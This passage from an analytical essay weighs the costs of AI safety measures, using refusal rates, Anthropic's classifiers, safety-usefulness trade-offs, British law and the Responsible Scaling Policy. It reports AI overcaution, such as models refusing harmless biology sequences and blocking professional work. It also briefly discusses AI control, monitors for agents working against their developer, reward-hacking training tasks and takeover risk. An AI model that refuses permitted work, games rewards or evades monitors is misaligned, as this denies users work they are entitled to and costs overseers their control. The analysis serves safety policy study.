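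Refusals of harmless requests are harder to count, partly because the result depends on whether you count requests or sessions. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. If a session has 50 requests and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a safeguard, then 0.1% of requests are affected but 4.9% of sessions (1 − 0.999^50). A company could truthfully publish either number. Both also include requests that the safeguard was right to stop, so somebody has to read a sample to estimate how many were harmless. How much a block annoys users also depends on what happens next. Fable 5 passes the blocked request to a less capable model, which is less annoying than a refusal.

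Averages also don't show who is affected most. Anthropic estimated that one set of safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop competing models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguards would affect at least 30% of their traffic. Companies often learn about false refusals from complaints, but Anthropic designed these safeguards to be invisible to users, so few people would complain.

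Biologists have had a similar problem. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often Claude models refused biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless ones and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. Sonnet 5 also refused more of the toxins, 82.8% compared with 76.4%, but that difference could be due to chance. Sonnet 5 therefore refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences for little or no clear gain in caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the harmless sequences, but it didn't refuse any of the toxins either, so a false-refusal rate means little without the refusal rate for dangerous requests.

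Lost secrecy is the hardest burden to quantify. Outside testers may learn how a model works, and a published description of a safeguard may help people get around it. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their classifiers for this reason. Customers can lose secrecy too. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to help detect attacks and reduce false refusals. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looked at it, but a law firm or hospital might still object.

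An adviser can at least ask who would gain access, what they could learn and how much of its lead the company would lose if that leaked. If a company thinks an outside test has a 2% chance of causing a leak that would shorten its lead by three months, the expected loss is about two days. The 2% will be a guess, but writing it down lets people challenge it, and the company may be able to lower the risk by having the testers work on its premises.

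### The safety-usefulness trade-off

These costs come in different units, so comparing safety measures requires a common unit. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a 2026 essay from a nonprofit that works on AI safety techniques, defines usefulness in several ways. One is how fast the developer moves towards its goals, compared with how fast it would move if it ignored the risk that its own AI takes harmful actions. A developer that is 5% slower by this definition loses about 18 days of progress a year.

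In the safety-usefulness trade-off model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, called its safety budget. It uses this budget on the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. People who want more safety can therefore work on techniques that reduce risk more for the same loss of usefulness, or try to raise the budget so that the developer can get more safety from existing techniques. A much larger budget might mean that the developer doesn't train or release a model whose risks it can't control.

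Suppose a frontier developer faces a 1% chance (100 in 10,000) each year that its AI causes a disaster, and will accept 5% slower progress to reduce it. An adviser proposes three measures:

- In a training review, engineers check the tasks that the model practises on and remove those that reward cheating.
- A monitor reads what the company's AI agents do on its own computers and stops suspicious actions.
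- Access limits reduce the number of people and agents who can copy the model's weights.

To keep the arithmetic simple, each measure deals with a separate route to disaster, so the benefits add up. So do the costs.

| Measures | Slower progress | Cut in the chance of disaster, per 10,000 | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | 2% | 16 | Yes |
| Monitor | 3% | 27 | Yes |
| Training review | 4% | 40 | Yes |
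| Monitor and access limits | 5% | 43 | Yes |
| Training review and access limits | 6% | 56 | No |
| Training review and monitor | 7% | 67 | No |
| All three | 9% | 83 | No |

The developer chooses the monitor and the access limits. The training review gives the largest cut for each 1% of slowdown (10, against 9 for the monitor and 8 for the access limits), but it uses so much of the budget that neither of the others fits alongside it.

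If automating part of the training review lowers its cost from 4% to 3%, the developer can fit both the review and the access limits within its budget, and the total cut rises from 43 to 56. Raising the budget from 5% to 6% has the same effect. Offering a smaller version of a measure can also help. If the developer could run the monitor on a third of its agents for a third of the cost and benefit, it could do the full training review and spend the remaining 1% on the partial monitor, for a cut of 49.

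Small errors in the estimates can change which choice is best. If the monitor actually costs 3.5%, the developer can no longer adopt it together with the access limits, and does best with the training review alone. An adviser should give the developer a range for each cost and check whether the recommendation changes between the low and high ends.

The budget is usually the least certain number. What the developer accepted in the past is a reasonable guide, such as how long it held back its last three models and why. The budget may also grow as the developer becomes more capable. Redwood Research argues that a developer making fast progress gains less from additional speed, so it should be willing to spend more on safety. However, advances spread to rivals through products, new hires, conversations and hacking, which weakens this effect.

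Redwood Research describes two situations in which the model works well. In one, the developer has the same values and beliefs as the adviser but can't slow down much, perhaps because it thinks letting a competitor a year behind catch up would be disastrous. In the other, the developer cares less about the risk but will make concessions up to some total limit, and lets the people who do care choose them. Valuable employees who could threaten to quit are the clearest example, because they know the company well enough to ask for the right things and would notice if it didn't follow through.

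The essay also mentions that staff at AI companies often complain about impractical suggestions from safety researchers. Its author found it healthy to think from the company's side, but worries that this led to too much thought about what people with little influence can get, and too little about how to bring about major changes. This is a fair warning about practicality in general, because an adviser who only proposes what fits the current budget won't find out whether the budget could grow.

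### When the developer has to satisfy somebody else

If a developer adopts safety measures mainly to satisfy its staff, outside assessors or a regulator, it will choose whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost, which may not be what reduces risk most. Suppose a news story makes employees angry that the company's chatbot discusses weapons. A prominent warning message might calm them at almost no cost, and the company might then feel no need to make its agents safer.

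Assessors must justify their conclusions to an audience, so they concentrate on what they can show. In the example, an assessor could test the monitor by planting 100 forbidden actions among the agents' work and counting how many the monitor stops. The training review is much harder to check, because an outsider would have to know which tasks rewarded cheating, and a model that behaves well in a test may still behave badly elsewhere.

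This matters most when the developer isn't sincere. Suppose a reluctant developer would deliver half the benefit of the training review, because nobody can tell a careful review from a hasty one, but 90% of the benefit of the monitor, because the assessor tests it. The expected cuts are then 20 for the review (half of 40) and about 24 for the monitor (90% of 27), so the monitor is now the better measure, although the review was better with an enthusiastic developer. Redwood Research gives a similar reason for its interest in AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from an AI system that may be working against its developer. It argues that outsiders can evaluate control techniques more reliably than attempts to give the system good goals.

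Redwood Research doubts that regulators could avoid the problem by capping the total risk and letting the company find the cheapest way to stay below the cap. It expects AI companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, which would seem insane to any regulator. So if a company's risk assessment came in below a cap that regulators would accept, Redwood Research would take this as a sign that the assessment was wrong. This argument depends on a risk estimate that many people would dispute. But even someone who thinks the risk is far lower should expect trouble with a cap that relies on the company's own calculation, since the company would gain from every optimistic assumption.

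The cost to the developer is only one part of political feasibility, which is how much effort it takes to get a company to act. Redwood Research lists other factors, including how easily people can understand the request, who likes it and how well outsiders can verify it. It thinks these may matter more than cost, but offers no data on how much each one matters. An adviser can find out whom the developer is trying to satisfy and ask those people what evidence they would accept. If they would accept a weak measure, persuading them to ask for a better one may do more to get it adopted than reducing its cost.

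### How the cost of a measure can fall

Anthropic's classifiers are an unusually well-documented case of a safeguard coming to need less computing. Sharma and colleagues had concluded that using 23.7% more computing was compatible with practical use. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the earlier system's added computing and refusals had limited its viability. The company's view of what was practical had changed once it had a more efficient system.

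They tried several designs and compared each with the previous generation:

| System | Computing cost, with the previous generation at 100 | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the request and the answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

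The single classifier refused fewer requests but cost 50% more to run. The researchers then put a smaller classifier in front, which screened all traffic and passed on only the roughly 10% that looked suspicious. Frequent errors were acceptable at this stage because the smaller classifier didn't refuse anything itself. This step, together with newer models and other engineering improvements, cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

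In the final system, a probe did the first check and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. A probe is a simple formula used to detect signs of dangerous content in calculations the main model has already done to write its answer. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving in computation with two of Google's open models. A probe on the larger one would take about 377,000 operations per token, whereas running the smaller one as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

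The 3.5 in the table means that the new safeguard costs 3.5% as much as the old one, not that it adds 3.5% to the cost of running Claude. If the old safeguard added 23.7% to that cost, the new one would add about 0.8%, which fits the roughly 1% given in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

The fall in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, a drop of 87%. Against the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for the previous generation, the drop is about a third. The 0.38% was the increase over a model without classifiers, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic noted at the time that it was not statistically significant. The final design also refused slightly more than the two-classifier design, so Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals in exchange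 for much less computing. None of these figures include the work of the 29 people who wrote the 2026 paper.

The method behind the 0.05% figure would be useful to any adviser. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the new system on real traffic as a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers classified each request without affecting what users saw. A developer that calls a filter too disruptive could do the same for a month and count what the filter would have blocked before deciding whether to use it.

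Anthropic seems to have decided that it needed a safeguard like the classifiers before they became cheap. The 2025 work was already part of the company's commitments under its own safety policy, and Anthropic then put many people to work on reducing the cost. A developer's commitment can make a measure practical, which is a reason to recommend some measures before they are cheap.

Costs can also go up again. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give real help to people developing biological weapons, so in June 2026 it blocked far more than before and sent most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model. It then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules with expert advice and retraining the filter. In Anthropic's tests, the August update diverted about 85% fewer biology requests, though professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked. In September,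 Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity. Refusing harmless requests had apparently begun to lose Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users had been looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

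These filters made Fable 5 less useful if Anthropic would otherwise have released the model without them. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the safeguards are what allow the company to offer the model to all users. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept the model from the public, the filters made it more useful. An adviser should ask what the developer would do without a measure before calling it a cost.

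Web encryption spread after it became cheaper and easier for millions of organisations to adopt. A website needs a certificate, a file that proves its identity, before browsers will trust an encrypted connection to it. For years most site owners had to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it. In December 2015 a nonprofit service called Let's Encrypt began giving certificates away, with software that could install and renew them automatically. Around 40% of page loads used encryption at the time. By early 2020 the figure was 81%, according to Let's Encrypt. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas et al., 2019) reported that the service had issued certificates for 223 million domain names by January 2019.

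Free certificates were not the only cause. Encryption was already spreading, Google began to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results in 2014, and from July 2018 Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "not secure". Banks and large shops had encrypted their sites when it was still expensive, because they couldn't do business safely without it. But low cost was probably necessary for many owners of small sites, who had little to protect and nobody to install a certificate. The case supports the view that lower cost raises the odds of adoption, especially for those with the least reason to adopt, but it doesn't separate the effect of price from that of Google's pressure.

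How soon a measure produces results also affects how much a developer will spend on it. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how the models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith et al., 2025).

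The reasons Lindsey gives are mostly about need, so this isn't simply a case of safety researchers giving in to commercial pressure. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read a model's output may miss more of what goes wrong. Models have also attacked real computer systems, and somebody has to find out why. Still, an adviser proposing research to such a team should now expect to be asked what it will achieve within 18 months. Work that needs five years may look impractical every year and so never start.

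### What British law means by "reasonably practicable"

Many duties in British safety law require employers to do what is "reasonably practicable", a well-developed standard for deciding how much cost is too much. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Part of the side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner, and the Board argued that it would cost too much to support every roadway in its mines. The Court of Appeal rejected this defence because the Board had not shown that supporting that particular roadway would have cost too much.

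Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than physically possible. Before any accident, the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avoid it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may refuse the measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and must prove this.

The courts have never set a number for "grossly disproportionate". As a starting point, Britain's nuclear inspectors have accepted costs of up to three times the benefit for reducing risks to workers. For the public, they have used a factor of two for low risks and ten for high ones.

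To apply the test to the example of the frontier developer, we need to express the costs and benefits in money. Suppose a disaster would cause $20 billion of harm and each 1% of slowdown costs the company $30 million a year. The training review cuts the chance of disaster by 40 in 10,000, which is worth $80 million a year.

| Measure | Benefit | Cost | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training review | $80 million | $120 million | 1.5 |
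| Monitor | $54 million | $90 million | 1.7 |
| Access limits | $32 million | $60 million | 1.9 |

A developer that adopted only measures worth more than they cost would reject all three. With a safety budget of 5%, it would adopt the monitor and the access limits. Under the British test, it would have to adopt all three and accept 9% slower progress, because none costs as much as twice its benefit. British regulators don't take a company's budget into account when they apply the test, so a developer couldn't reject a measure as unreasonable merely because it couldn't afford it.

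The test does allow some refusals. Suppose the adviser also wanted the company to stop all internal use of its AI agents for three months a year. This would slow progress by 25%, at a cost of $750 million, and cut the chance of disaster by another 5 in 10,000, a benefit worth $10 million. The cost is 75 times the benefit, so the company could reasonably say no.

Whether or not AI developers have a legal duty of this kind, the test is useful because it requires the developer to explain why a measure costs too much, whereas an adviser normally has to explain why it is worth the cost. Its weakness is that it depends on an estimate of risk. Mine owners knew roughly how often roadways collapsed, but nobody has comparable figures for disasters caused by AI. If the chance of a disaster, and so the reduction from each measure, were a tenth of what the adviser assumed, the three ratios would be 15,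 17 and 19, and the developer could refuse everything. If it were ten times higher, all three measures would clearly be worth their cost. When a measure passes the test only on one side's estimate of the risk, the test doesn't settle the disagreement, but it does show that the two sides disagree about the risk.

### When refusing is reasonable

Computer users mostly ignore security experts' advice to choose strong passwords, read web addresses carefully and heed certificate warnings. In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that these users, whom experts tend to call lazy or ignorant, are being economically rational, because following the advice takes more of their time than the attacks would.

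Herley asked readers to imagine an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. That averages six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than a second a day to follow therefore wastes more time than it saves, even if it stops the attack completely. Experts overlook this because they assign no value to users' time. Herley estimated that, at twice the minimum wage, an hour from each of the 180 million Americans then online was worth about $2.6 billion.

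If a developer's 1,000 engineers each spend ten minutes a day on safety checks, that comes to about 40,000 hours a year. If the incidents these checks prevent would take 5,000 hours to repair, the engineers have good reason to object. Running the checks only on risky changes might bring the time they take below the time they save.

But Herley's users were mostly deciding about their own time and losses, whereas much of the harm from an AI system falls on people outside the company. If the same incidents would also take up 100,000 hours of customers' time, the checks save 65,000 hours overall, although the company still loses time by doing them. It is then rational for the company to refuse, even though refusing is bad for everyone else. Refusing would still fail the British test, which gives risks to the public the same weight as risks to the company's own staff. An adviser can try to reduce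 the burden on the company. Otherwise, somebody has to make the company bear more of the harm or pay it to do the checks. Some measures will still be too burdensome for any one company to take unless its competitors do too.

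## What to recommend when no developer will act alone

Some safety measures would put a company so far behind its rivals that it won't take them alone. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case. The company promised such a measure in 2023, carried out the first stage in 2025, and dropped the rest in February 2026 as unrealistic for a single company. Nine months later, it voluntarily carried out a small version of what it had dropped by delaying its next model.

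### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, when language models were essentially chat programs. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it was the first safety framework from a frontier developer, and 11 other companies had published their own by early 2026.

The policy rested on if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would have to pause. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it couldn't yet tell what such capable models would need. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described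 the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels".

The promise had an exception from the start, but in 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund point out that this made every commitment conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be binding.

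Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had expected the policy's promise to push its own staff to build safeguards faster and lead rivals to copy it. It had also expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the company could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to implement alone, and hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help.

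The first stage worked. In May 2025 Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect, including the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company concluded that the standard was feasible at a reasonable cost, and that the policy had made it develop better safeguards than it otherwise would have. Outsiders can't check the second claim, because it concerns the company's own motives, but it is consistent with Anthropic's continued work to make the classifiers cheaper.

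Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it met the standard. The earlier rules had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats they covered. The new rules excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic sensibly reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. But anyone who cites ASL-3 as proof that an ambitious promise can be realistic should add that the company was free to adjust the promise.

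### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it said would contain "more realistic unilateral commitments". A unilateral commitment is one that a developer promises to keep regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change.

Anthropic's capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. The company applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking anyone else to do the same.

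Another was the political climate. Governments had moved slowly and begun to put competitiveness and growth first, and US federal discussions of safety had made little progress.

Finally, Anthropic thought a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. Its example came from RAND, a research organisation that has defined security levels for protecting model weights. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. RAND found SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

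RAND's finding supports the revision less than it may seem to. The standard that now appears only in Anthropic's recommendations for the industry is roughly SL4, one level below the one in RAND's finding. The announcement doesn't cite any finding that SL4 is impossible. SL4 may well be very expensive, and according to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stressed how much effort even the ASL-3 protections had taken. But a very expensive standard calls for a different response from an adviser than an impossible one does.

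The promise to pause raised a different problem. Any company can stop training a model without a new technique or outside help. But Anthropic argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

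So SL5 was unrealistic with the methods and powers Anthropic had, but research and government help could make it possible. They would do little to make a pause more attractive, because the obstacle there was Anthropic's competitors. A pause would become more attractive only if rivals acted differently or Anthropic expected them to.

Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected this option because it would have undermined the point of the policy. Williams and Freund add that the old version gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger a very costly safeguard or even a pause.

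### Separate plans for the company and the industry

Version 3.0 has one list of measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors, and another of measures that it thinks the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risk low. These are shortened versions of three of the entries:

| Ability of the AI | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
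|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helps expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
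| Dramatically speeds up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test the models' alignment and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that neither the most capable states nor the company's own insiders, including its chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

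For known kinds of weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry. The gap between what it promises and what it recommends widens as the AI becomes more capable. In the last row, the company promises to do certain kinds of work, while it recommends that the industry achieve a certain level of safety.

Anthropic also made some commitments that depend on competitors. It will delay development as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development. None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which may well be the usual situation, since the leading US companies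 are rarely more than a few months apart.

The remaining plans are in a public roadmap of goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. This is some evidence that a company can keep a non-binding promise, though Anthropic chose a goal it thought achievable and judged the result itself.

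### What later versions changed

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and still listed version 3.4 as current in early December. None of the revisions restored the promise to pause. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which Anthropic said had always been true. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases that its commitments don't cover. An adviser can use this wording to show that a pause would be consistent with company policy, but not to hold the company to one.

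Some changes strengthened outside oversight. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, request outside reviews of the company's published risk assessments and approve the reviewers. Other changes weakened oversight. Version 3.0 had promised the complete, unredacted assessments to all staff with regular clearance, but version 3.4 requires Anthropic to show them to at least 200 employees.

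The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research needed the most work. In version 3.0, it was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. By version 3.4, Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it saw or expected progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of AI. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, so AI development scales up by a factor of 9. At double the rate, two years of progress fit into one, so the factor is 81 (9 × 9), not 18. Anthropic would not count a case in which AI sped up research but other obstacles slowed it down by as much, because overall progress would be no faster.

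Events in November 2026 illustrated the ambiguity Anthropic had complained about in this threshold. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had access to internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day before telling investors this, the company had said its newest model probably didn't meet the threshold by itself. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where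 the company is heading.

Before February, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to make the case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy sets a much higher threshold. Crossing it commits the company to the plans in the last row of the table, and to a delay only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are demonstrably safe.

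### Objections to the revision

Williams and Freund wrote their assessment for the research blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but the views are their own. At first they disliked the revision, mainly because dropping the promise made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else. If Anthropic instead says in a published document that the risk is unacceptable and releases the model anyway, it will cause much less alarm.

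They also discussed the complaint that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Someone who feels misled about the old policy has little reason to trust the new one. Another worry is that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might now weaken them without adding the transparency Anthropic offered in exchange. And if the real obstacle is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should, by its own logic, have campaigned harder for regulation.

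Even so, Williams and Freund came to see the revision more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment nobody would follow. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and it kept all its existing safeguards.

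This is a good defence of admitting that a promise has become unrealistic, but it doesn't show that Anthropic replaced the promise with as much as it could have. Williams and Freund themselves suggest modest additions that would need neither a rival's cooperation nor a scientific breakthrough, such as minimum spending on the safety goals in the roadmap, or board approval before the company releases models above a certain capability. An adviser who hears that a measure is unrealistic for one company can ask which parts are unrealistic, and ask the company to adopt the rest.

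The revision also changed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with a high standard and could lower it if competitors were careless, whereas now it begins with a lower standard and will raise it if competitors are careful or far behind. The two policies would require the same safeguards if everyone knew what competitors were doing, but only the old one called for strong safeguards when nobody was sure.

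### What happened in late 2026

In the July letter, 1,386 employees of frontier companies, by the count in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing development across the whole frontier. They didn't ask their employers to slow down alone, and wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to do so.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI company publicly agreed the same day, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026), though Nvidia's chief executive had already spoken against the idea. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the US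 seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed on its own to giving evaluators this access and has since begun working with them.

Public agreement among the companies' leaders made a joint slowdown look more realistic but also created a legal problem. US antitrust law can forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, even if they mean well. Within a week, chatbot subscribers sued the companies, claiming that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most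 of the experts who answered its question about a formal exemption opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Until regulators provide that guidance, an adviser who proposes an agreement between companies should involve an antitrust lawyer early.

A company that decides on its own to slow down avoids most of this. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company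 also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other safety projects, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it paused the general release of new frontier models.

In February, Anthropic had declined to promise a pause that its competitors might not match. In November, it chose a delay that no law required and no competitor had promised to match. Competition therefore doesn't make every unilateral delay unrealistic. This doesn't mean that a full pause was realistic too, because Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself after seeing where its rivals stood, whereas the 2023 promise would have applied for as long as the safeguards took, however fast the rivals were moving.

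How much the delay hurt the company is also uncertain. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced the delay, called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought the company was less worried than before about Chinese competitors, which would make a delay less harmful. Outsiders can't settle this, though moving 100 people is hard to explain as a mere pause between models. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though perhaps for other reasons.

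### How much time a delay buys

A developer may sacrifice a lot for a measure that achieves little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. The postponement is much shorter than six weeks because the company's research continues while pretraining is delayed.

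Anthropic also announced an experiment that sounds smaller. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggested that the law should require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland's median estimates were:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
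|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

If the company keeps it up throughout a period of rapid progress, the 14-day wait has more effect than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures would delay superintelligence by nearly that long.

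All these figures come from one forecasting model with wide uncertainty, so the second set doesn't confirm the first. They also leave out what Anthropic does with the time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to build security that stops a foreign government from stealing the next model, the delay could be well worth it even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. An adviser who asks for a delay should therefore also specify what work the company must finish before training starts.

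### Four ways to make the request

An adviser might think no company should train its next model until a hostile state couldn't steal it, and a company might reply that it can't do this alone.

The adviser can ask for the feasible part, which the company can do without waiting for anyone. For example, by March it could halve the number of people who can copy the weights. If this works, rivals may adopt it. Amodei describes this happening through hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but it suggests that an adviser should favour measures that job candidates and customers can see. The danger is that the company does the feasible part and considers the problem solved.

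The adviser can instead ask for the full measure, which is to do no training until the weights are safe from states. This makes the most sense if the company is deciding whether to do something irreversible, or if smaller measures would hardly reduce the risk. The company will probably refuse, but its reasons can still be useful. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and these two objections need different replies. An agreement with China might make a pause more feasible, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks the benefits of AI make a pause undesirable.

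A third approach is to ask each company to act only if the others do. This works best if each company would rather have everyone slow down than race ahead alone, because each then needs only to know that the others will slow down too. If each would rather race while the others wait, promises won't be enough, and someone has to check that companies keep them and penalize those that don't. The September statements suggest that several leaders would prefer a joint slowdown, but the leaders risked little by making them.

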